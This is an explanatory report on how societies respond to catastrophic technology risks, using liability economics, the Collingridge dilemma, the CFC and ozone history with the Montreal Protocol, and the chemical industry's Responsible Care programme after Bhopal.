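# Market, voluntary, democratic and regulatory responses to catastrophic technology risk

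## Four ways to respond to a dangerous technology, and what waiting costs

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that those who cause it could not pay for it or nobody could undo it. Several modern technologies carry such a risk. A leak from a chemical plant can kill thousands of people in a night. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments now ask whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also poses a catastrophic risk.

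Societies have dealt with catastrophic technology risks in four main ways: leaving the matter to markets, relying on companies or scientists to restrain themselves, waiting for voters and legislatures to decide, and imposing binding rules. All four take time, and the harm may come first. But a rule that comes too early or targets the wrong thing can also deprive people of the technology's benefits.

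### The four responses

A market response is pressure for safer conduct that no rule requires. The pressure can come from customers, investors, competitors, insurers or people claiming damages. For example, an insurer might charge a careless factory higher premiums.

A voluntary measure is a pledge, code or practice that a company, industry or profession adopts without being legally required to. When an industry or profession applies such a measure to its own members, it is called self-regulation. Many AI developers publish a safety framework that states which risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework that one company writes for itself is a voluntary measure but not self-regulation.

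In the democratic process, the public decides through elections, legislatures, referendums and local votes. The result may be a rule or a decision not to have one. Regulation is a binding rule that is in force and backed by an authority that can penalise those who break it. A statute that takes effect in two years does not yet count as regulation.

In practice the four responses overlap. Most regulation comes from a democratic process, since a legislature either writes the rule or authorizes an agency to write it. Claims for damages are a form of market pressure, but they depend on courts and liability law. Companies often adopt voluntary measures because they expect a law if they do nothing. A regulator or credible threat of law that backs a voluntary measure is called a regulatory backstop.

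Because the responses overlap, it is hard to tell which one worked. If accidents fall after an industry adopts a code, the cause may be the code, fear of a statute, or the closure of the oldest plants. Judging a response requires estimating what would have happened under a different one, and such estimates are usually rough.

### Why a firm may decline a precaution worth taking

The economic case for intervening starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. A firm that counts only its own costs will spend too little on protecting its neighbours. Liability law can correct this, because a firm that must pay for all the harm it does has as much reason to prevent it as the victims do, but this remedy fails for catastrophic risks.

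Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $20 billion a year. A precaution costing $5 billion a year would halve that chance, saving society an expected $10 billion a year. The technology belongs to a firm worth $100 billion. If the disaster happens, the courts can take at most that $100 billion, and other people bear the remaining $1.9 trillion. Halving a 1% chance of losing $100 billion is worth $0.5 billion a year to the firm's owners, so they decline to spend $5 billion on the precaution, even if they fully understand the danger.

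This is the judgment-proof problem, the weakening of liability when a firm could cause more damage than its assets can cover. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) worked out its consequences. A person with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a judgment of $100,000 than one of $30,000. He may therefore take too little care, or take up an activity he ought to leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose. Legislatures have sometimes capped liability themselves, as the US did for nuclear operators. In the invented case, society should want the technology only if its benefits exceed $15 billion a year, the combined cost of the precaution and the remaining expected loss. The firm will run it, without the precaution, for any profit above $1 billion.

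A firm's incentive to take care depends partly on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it is liable only if it took less than due care. Proper care therefore removes liability under negligence, but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. Shavell shows that, as a result, parties start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence. If courts treated the missing precaution as negligent, the invented firm would buy it once it was worth $500 billion, compared with $1 trillion under strict liability. At $100 billion, it would not buy the precaution under either rule.

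The firm will not buy full insurance either. At a fair price, full cover would cost it $20 billion a year, while it can expect to lose only $1 billion a year uninsured. The other $19 billion would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell finds that below a critical level of assets, even a risk-averse party buys no cover at all.

A government can require firms to carry liability insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies. Compulsory insurance tends to work when insurers can see how careful their customers are. The hypothetical precaution would cut the fair premium by $10 billion, so the firm would willingly spend $5 billion on it. When insurers can't see how careful their customers are, being insured weakens the incentive to take care. Both requirements can also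 keep out poorer parties whose activities are worthwhile. Insurance has a further problem with the largest risks, because an insurer without $2 trillion is also judgment-proof.

### When rules do better than liability

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, made the choice between the two depend on four conditions:

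- whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay for the full harm;
- whether they would actually face a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when private parties understand the danger better than regulators do, because liability leaves them to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Liability also often costs less to administer, since courts have work to do only after an accident. The case for regulation is stronger when those who cause harm could not pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. Shavell concluded that direct constraints suit many of the activities that governments already regulate heavily, especially those that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

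A companion paper puts the first three conditions into algebra. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets x stand for what a party spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h for the harm. The best level of care for society is the x that makes this sum smallest:

x + p(x) · h

A party with assets y, whom victims would sue with probability q, minimises something else:

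x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

The true harm is replaced by the smaller of the harm and the party's assets, multiplied by the chance that someone sues. Victims may not sue because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. In the invented example, the harm h is $2 trillion and the firm's assets y are $100 billion, so a firm certain to be sued has one-twentieth of the proper incentive. If victims sued only half the time, it would have one-fortieth.

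Regulation falls short in the model for a different reason. The regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care appropriate to the average risk, which makes safer firms take too much care and more dangerous firms too little. Regulation still beats liability if firms have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or pose similar enough risks. Over a wide middle range, the best policy is to use both, with a standard somewhat laxer than would be best under regulation alone, because the riskier firms will exceed it for fear of damages. Once the incentive from liability is weak enough, adding it to regulation gains nothing.

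Catastrophic risks fall towards that last end, since by definition the harm either exceeds what those responsible could pay or cannot be repaired. This is a serious argument for rules, but it relies on the basic model's assumption that the regulator knows the average danger and can make everyone comply. That may be close to true for a mature industry, but with a new technology, perhaps no one inside or outside the firms knows the average danger.

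### What a threat of law can do

Industries do adopt voluntary measures, sometimes at real expense, and one reason is politics. In this account, though, such measures would seem to have poor prospects. A firm that pays for a precaution alone has higher costs than its rivals. If the whole industry agrees to pay, each member has a reason to free-ride, enjoying the good name the scheme creates without bearing its costs, because customers who cannot see inside the plants will trust all the members equally.

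Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a campaign for regulation as something like a new competitor entering a market. Campaigning takes time and money, so consumers will do it only if they expect to gain more from a law than they spend. A company would try to deter an ordinary competitor by making entry less profitable, but firms deter a campaign by voluntarily making consumers better off in advance, until a law would add too little to justify campaigning.

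In a hypothetical case, a law on factory emissions would be worth $100 million to the people living nearby, and a campaign to pass it would cost them $30 million. If the factories voluntarily make cuts worth $70 million, a law would add only $30 million, so the residents have no reason to campaign. They are $70 million better off, the same as if they had campaigned and won, while the factories avoid the last and probably most expensive part of the clean-up. If the residents were better organised and a campaign cost them only $10 million, the factories would have to offer cuts worth $90 million.

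So the same threat of regulation prompts voluntary action and helps to forestall a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for the first effect in American records of toxic chemical releases. They used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for the likelihood of regulation, and found that a stronger threat led firms to release less. But places with many conservationists may also put pressure on factories in other ways, such as through local customers or employees.

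Another weakness of the bargain is that it protects only those who could have campaigned for a law, which matters more for catastrophic risks than for ordinary pollution. People in other countries or not yet born can't threaten a firm with legislation, so a voluntary measure just large enough to satisfy local voters may leave them worse off than the law would have.

Voluntary programmes can also exist because the threat is absent. In a public voluntary agreement, a government gives firms modest technical help and good publicity if they reach certain environmental goals. Earlier papers described such agreements as a cheap and superior way to head off clumsy regulation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out an environmental tax. A signed agreement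 is consistent with either explanation, so telling them apart requires knowing what the government could have passed instead.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People writing rules for a technology need to know what it will do, and they tend to find out late. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive because firms have built factories, other products depend on the technology, and workers and voters have something to lose.

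Waiting may make a response ineffective, which is a worse problem than added expense. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where harm spreads quickly from one part of a system to another, the case for a forceful response can weaken over time even as the evidence improves, because the response no longer works. The paper compares this to a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may do very little a month later.

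Early regulation has also gone wrong. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), which discusses work on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that early attempts to regulate activity in cyberspace sometimes over-extended. A legislature that acts first may also not know what to regulate. Maas doubts that bans on particular AI techniques would work, since the techniques either have both harmful and harmless uses or do not correspond to any identifiable harm. He would have regulators look at capabilities instead.

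Collingridge did not think the dilemma insoluble. He favoured arrangements that people can adapt as evidence comes in, a part of his work that gets less attention than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling revisit this work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, in light of current concerns about responsible and accountable innovation. One can calculate what is lost by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, at least in a simple case.

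### What a year of waiting costs

The cost of waiting is the extra harm and expense from acting later, minus what people save and the value of what they learn in the meantime. Suppose the invented technology's yearly chance of causing the $2 trillion loss is either 1% or 0.2%, each equally likely, and society will learn which after one year. The precaution still costs $5 billion a year and halves that chance.

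If the true figure is 1%, a rule requiring the precaution brings a net gain of $5 billion a year, as before. If it is 0.2%, the expected loss is only $4 billion a year. Halving that saves $2 billion, so the rule brings a net loss of $3 billion a year. A legislature that passes the rule today can expect a net gain of $1 billion in the first year, the average of the two results.

Now suppose the legislature can repeal the rule. After a year it keeps the rule if the danger is high and repeals it if the danger is low, for an average gain of $2.5 billion a year from then on. A legislature that waited would have the same information by then and make the same choice, so its later gains would be the same. Acting now is worth $1 billion more than waiting because it adds the first year's gain.

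Suppose instead that the rule is permanent, perhaps because the industry has rebuilt its plants around it or because the firms that sell the precaution have become a powerful lobby. Acting now then brings an average of $1 billion a year, because half the time society is paying for protection it does not need. Waiting brings nothing in the first year and $2.5 billion in the second, so its total benefit is greater by the end of the second year.

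| Expected net gain so far, $ billion (invented figures) | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, repeal possible | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Act now, repeal impossible | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

Waiting may let the technology become entrenched. If the precaution costs $5 billion a year when fitted at the start but $8 billion a year when fitted after a year of growth, waiting yields an average gain of only $1 billion a year from the second year on. Even a rule that nobody can repeal does better, and it stays $1 billion ahead. Whether to act or wait depends on whether an unnecessary rule is harder to undo than a technology that has spread without one.

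The result also depends on how long it takes to learn whether the technology is dangerous. If that took ten years, waiting would not overtake the permanent rule until the seventeenth year, even if the precaution still cost $5 billion. Learning from the accident record alone would take far longer. One year without a disaster would lower the odds that the technology is the dangerous kind from 50% to 49.8%, and after fifty years without one they would still be about 40%. Delay adds almost no knowledge unless somebody studies near misses, tests the equipment or does the research. The starting odds of 50% are also invented. For real technologies, they would depend on how often warnings of this sort have proved false, which researchers have tried to count.

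These sums leave out a lot when the loss is permanent. They use averages, which are a poor guide for a society that can suffer the disaster only once, though they serve an insurer with thousands of policies fairly well. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster over twenty years is 18%. The precaution lowers it to just under 10%. The table also counts gains for those who wait in the second and third years even if the disaster came in the first, which makes no sense if the disaster destroyed what the rule was meant to protect. An early ban can also cause permanent losses, since ending it does not help people who have already died for lack of a treatment it kept off the market.

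A permanent loss can't be valued by the cost of repairs, so the $2 trillion figure depends on how much weight one gives to later years. A loss of $100 billion a year forever is equivalent to $2 trillion today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and $10 trillion at 1%. At $10 trillion, the precaution is worth its $5 billion annual cost even if the yearly chance of catastrophe is only 0.2%, because it prevents an average of $10 billion a year in losses. The legislature would then want the rule whatever the evidence showed, so it would have no reason to wait to find out.

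## CFCs and the ozone layer

Engineers at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s because the gases in refrigerators at the time were toxic or flammable. CFCs are neither, and they react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and air conditioners, and as solvents for cleaning electronic parts.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*, which argued that this stability was the danger. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

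Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, last about 50 and 100 years in the air. The ozone layer would therefore stay thin long after production stopped, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

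Molina and Rowland worked from laboratory chemistry and estimates of how fast CFCs were building up, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. Liability law offered little help, since no one with skin cancer could have shown which company's CFCs, if any, had caused it.

### Spray cans

Consumers were the first to respond. In the mid-1970s spray cans accounted for about half of US CFC use, and as news spread of the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, many Americans switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator on ozone, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the US market for spray cans shrank by nearly two-thirds before any federal rule. The change was also cheap for manufacturers because butane and propane, though flammable,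 cost less than CFCs.

Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. In March 1978, federal agencies issued a national ban that stopped the manufacture of CFCs for nearly all sprays that October. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. In 1980, the European Community, whose companies were also large producers, only asked its members to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level.

This was a quick response to a theory, but it affected only the uses where people could easily do without CFCs. Someone buying a refrigerator in 1978 had no CFC-free model to choose. Companies reporting to the chemical industry's survey made about 810,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974. Consumers and national bans cut that by about a quarter, to about 600,000 tonnes in 1982, but refrigeration and foams drove it back up to about 807,000 tonnes in 1987.

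### DuPont's promise

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements the next year. DuPont set no deadline and did not say what evidence would be enough, so it could decide both for itself, and it argued against regulation in the meantime.

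By 1980 DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs, but it expected them to cost much more and to need years of toxicity testing. That October the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on total CFC production. The Reagan administration, which took office three months later, did not pursue the proposal, and DuPont soon cut back its research. No refrigerator maker would pay several times as much for a coolant while CFCs were legal.

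The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences periodically estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant. It put the loss at about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A government waiting for better evidence before acting would have become less worried with each report.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone readings over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200. (A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.) None of the models had predicted an ozone hole, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Each winter a ring of wind around Antarctica, the polar vortex, traps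 air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that enable rapid destruction of ozone (NOAA, 2026).

DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986 and again increased its spending on substitutes. But in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It had kept its promise, but only after governments had agreed to halve production. The promise may have made the reversal easier, but it did not reduce DuPont's output in the years when no law was likely.

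### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the Halley Bay paper appeared. The treaty committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFC production. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, was the first agreement to limit production worldwide. The United States had sought cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community preferred something close to a freeze, and they settled on a cut of 50%.

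When governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to large cuts in CFCs, they did not yet know what caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were still flying through it, and the measurements that firmly tied it to chlorine came out two weeks later.

The Protocol binds governments, which then pass laws that bind companies. It limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country can meet its limit with more of one gas and less of another, because the treaty weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys. Parties have tightened the schedule several times:

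| Year | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFCs from their 1986 level by the end of the 1990s; freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| 1990 | End CFCs by 2000; create a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992 | Bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996; add HCFCs, their first replacements |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, later replacements that spare ozone but warm the climate |

The deadlines in the first three rows are for richer countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 to end CFC production and use, apart from a few exemptions.

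Two ways of changing the treaty made this tightening possible. Parties can speed up the schedule for a gas the treaty already covers by a vote that binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a gas requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

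The Montreal Protocol restricts trade to discourage countries from staying outside the treaty and selling CFCs to everyone else. Members may not trade the controlled gases with non-members, or buy products from them that contain the gases, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore have lost more of its export market each time another country joined.

Poorer countries had good reason to hold back from the treaty, because richer ones had emitted most of the CFCs. China and India joined only after the 1990 meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund's finances are tight. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between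 $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica.

### Why producers changed sides

American producers had already lost most of their spray-can business and faced possible further controls at home. An environmental group had sued the EPA for failing to act, and a settlement set a deadline for the agency to decide on new rules. If only the United States regulated, European companies could keep selling CFCs, but a treaty would bind them too. Here the threat of regulation led firms to support a rule instead of offering voluntary cuts to prevent one.

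Profit may have been another motive. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont saw a chance to replace a cheap commodity with more expensive chemicals that few rivals could make. Some European officials suspected at the time that the Americans had substitutes ready. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the idea of a secret substitute, and the fact that DuPont had let its research lapse for several years supports him. But a company could expect to do well without a finished product if it thought it could develop one faster than its competitors once the law had created a market.

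### The world avoided

*What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world without the controls, in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. It used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and air circulation affect one another. By 2020 the simulated world had 17% less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67% less. In the 2050s the stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in its lower part fell almost to zero. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled in summer.

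*The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (Young et al., 2021) added the effect on plants. Its simulation also had CFCs growing by 3% a year, and linked models of ozone and climate to a model of how vegetation and soils store carbon. Stronger ultraviolet light stunted the simulated plants, and by 2080–2099 land held 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon than in a world with controls. That was enough to add 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and cause 0.5–1.0°C of warming, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves. The ranges are wide because researchers know little about how much ultraviolet light slows the growth of different plants.

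Both papers depend on the assumption of 3% annual growth. That was modest compared with the reported output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, which grew by about 6% a year between 1982 and 1987. But 3% growth for 78 years means a tenfold increase, and it is hard to believe that people would have kept increasing production while the ozone layer disappeared. The simulations are good evidence of what unlimited CFC use would have done, but they do not compare the Protocol with a weaker treaty or with one signed ten years later.

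The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the UN's weather agency, which sponsors the assessments with the UN's environment programme. The Antarctic date may prove optimistic, since Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, gives the 2070s for the recovery of the ozone hole. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

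The ozone layer's recovery is delayed partly because the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these emissions are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade.

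A single year's ozone hole is limited evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes an estimate that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

### What the years from 1974 to 1987 cost

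According to industry figures, reporting companies made about 20 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in all, including about 9 million from 1975 to 1987. If the decline in production that followed 1987 had begun after 1974 and proceeded at the same pace, the total would have been roughly 11 million tonnes. These companies had actually made that much by the end of 1979, when the ozone hole was only starting to form, so the hole might have remained small.

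The figure of 9 million tonnes is an upper limit, because nobody could have replaced the CFCs in refrigerators so quickly in 1975. A worldwide ban on CFC sprays was feasible by 1979, as the American ban shows. If sprays used about a third of CFC output from then until 1987, a worldwide ban would have prevented the production of about 2 million tonnes. The avoidable excess was therefore between 2 and 9 million tonnes, or roughly a tenth to almost half of everything the companies made.

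The effect on health is harder to estimate. In *Estimates of Ozone Depletion and Skin Cancer Incidence to Examine the Vienna Convention Achievements*, Slaper and colleagues (1996) calculated that even under the strict 1992 schedule, skin cancer rates would peak around 2060 at almost 10% above normal. If the harm is proportional to tonnage, the delay accounts for an increase of about 1–5% at the peak. It may well not be, because the chemistry over Antarctica depends on thresholds and other gases contributed too. People may also change how much time they spend in the sun.

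CFCs also trap heat. Over a century, 9 million tonnes of CFCs warm the climate about as much as 70–85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or around two years of current global emissions. The lower figure of 2 million tonnes would be equivalent to about 15–20 billion tonnes. Ozone loss cools the climate, which offsets part of this warming, and the substitutes would also have caused some warming.

These costs have to be weighed against the savings from postponing the switch and the value of what people learned by waiting. Butane was cheaper than CFCs in sprays, so postponing that change saved almost nothing, but waiting did save money on refrigeration. People learned less than they could have, because DuPont suspended its research on substitutes for several of those years and the models began predicting less ozone loss just before the hole appeared. The most valuable knowledge came from the measurements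 at Halley Bay, which were part of a monitoring programme begun in the 1950s for other reasons.

### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 the treaty had ended nearly all legal production of CFC-11, so its atmospheric concentration should have fallen steadily. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, and estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. A widening difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia.

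The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather models to trace polluted air back to its origin. It found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase, but the stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world.

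China inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise, according to two 2021 papers. The rule worked once somebody found the violation, but finding it took more than five years and depended on a few monitoring stations happening to be in the right place. This weakness remains, and at their November 2026 meeting the parties could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

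### Were CFCs an easy case?

A sceptic could say that CFCs were so easy to deal with that they offer few lessons. A small number of large chemical companies made most of them. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the same companies could sell the replacements. A company whose whole business is the dangerous product would have far more to lose.

The benefits were also unusually large compared with the costs. A 1988 EPA analysis estimated that the original Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. Most of the benefits came from avoiding skin cancer deaths over the following century. The analysis also found that the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if no other country had cut CFCs, so it had little reason to free-ride on others.

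The objection is weaker on substitutes. Good ones existed for sprays in 1974, but in 1987 none were on the market for most refrigerators and car air conditioners. Many appeared only after governments had set deadlines. Electronics companies, for example, had considered CFC solvents nearly indispensable, yet in January 1988 AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a compound derived from citrus fruit. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it estimated that ending CFC use entirely, and sooner, would cost $2.45 per kilogram. These are forecasts, not measured costs, but they suggest that the rule itself made the problem easier to solve.

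The small number of producers and the large benefits also did not lead to quick action. Both conditions held throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, when production recovered and the EPA's proposed limit lapsed. They help explain the treaty's success much more than its timing.

Some of the replacements caused problems of their own. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and world production and consumption of them peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). When US regulators banned CFC asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, patented inhalers with a different propellant displaced cheap generic ones. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that insured patients' average payment per prescription had risen from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Inhalers accounted for a tiny share of all CFCs, so banning them later would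 have done very little harm to the ozone layer.

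## Chemical plants after Bhopal

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Water had entered a storage tank and started a reaction that turned the liquid chemical into gas. The plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration system that would have slowed the reaction, and the flare tower that should have burned off escaping gas was awaiting repairs. India's official death toll eventually passed 5,000, and some estimates reach 20,000.

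American judges sent the victims' lawsuits to India, and in 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million. Indian authorities later recognised more than half a million victims, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each before interest. The company had assets worth billions and could have paid much more. Liability was weak here because of how the courts handled the claims.

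American chemical companies began to respond within months. In February 1985 industry leaders asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers to lead an effort to prevent catastrophic accidents, and in March the institute founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, according to CCPS (2026). The centre published voluntary guidance on finding hazards.

### Responsible Care

The industry's best-known response was Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified the programme. Its roughly 180 members made most of the country's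 chemicals, and each had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the association.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (keeping dangerous chemicals contained), employee health, distribution, and the safe use of products by customers. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

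Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody from outside checked it, whereas a safety regulator backed the nuclear operators' own scheme. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose.

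Campaigners tested the programme's promise that members would be open about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

### Did members pollute less?

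King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

A tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They based the weights on how large a spill has to be before a company must report it. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. A plant's total emissions E are the sum of the pounds released of each chemical, e, multiplied by its weight, w:

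E = Σ w · e

Big plants usually emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions E* expected from each plant, given its number of employees, its branch of the industry and the year. The difference between the plant's actual emissions and this estimate, E − E*, shows whether it is dirtier or cleaner than its peers. They divided this difference by the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread among similar plants, and averaged the results across each firm's plants to get a score for the firm.

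Members were dirtier than their peers when the programme began. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 on this scale each year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over six years. The comparison allowed for each firm's size, its starting emissions, how much of its business was in chemicals and how well known it was. (To measure the last of these, King and Lenox asked business students which companies they recognised.)

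The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. This test is demanding because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so an association could truthfully have reported large cuts by its members. But after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start than they were.

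### Free riders and poor performers

A programme with no checks attracts heavy polluters, because they are the most likely targets of lawsuits and campaigns and so gain most from a label that makes them look like other firms. Once they join, they can free-ride on the other members' efforts. Large companies such as DuPont had a reason to take part honestly, because they had such a large stake in the industry's reputation, but they could not make smaller members do the same.

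Emissions were public, but a neighbour would have needed something like King and Lenox's calculations to tell good members from bad ones. There is also evidence that the label protected members' reputations, even though their emissions had not fallen any faster than other companies'. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its programme.

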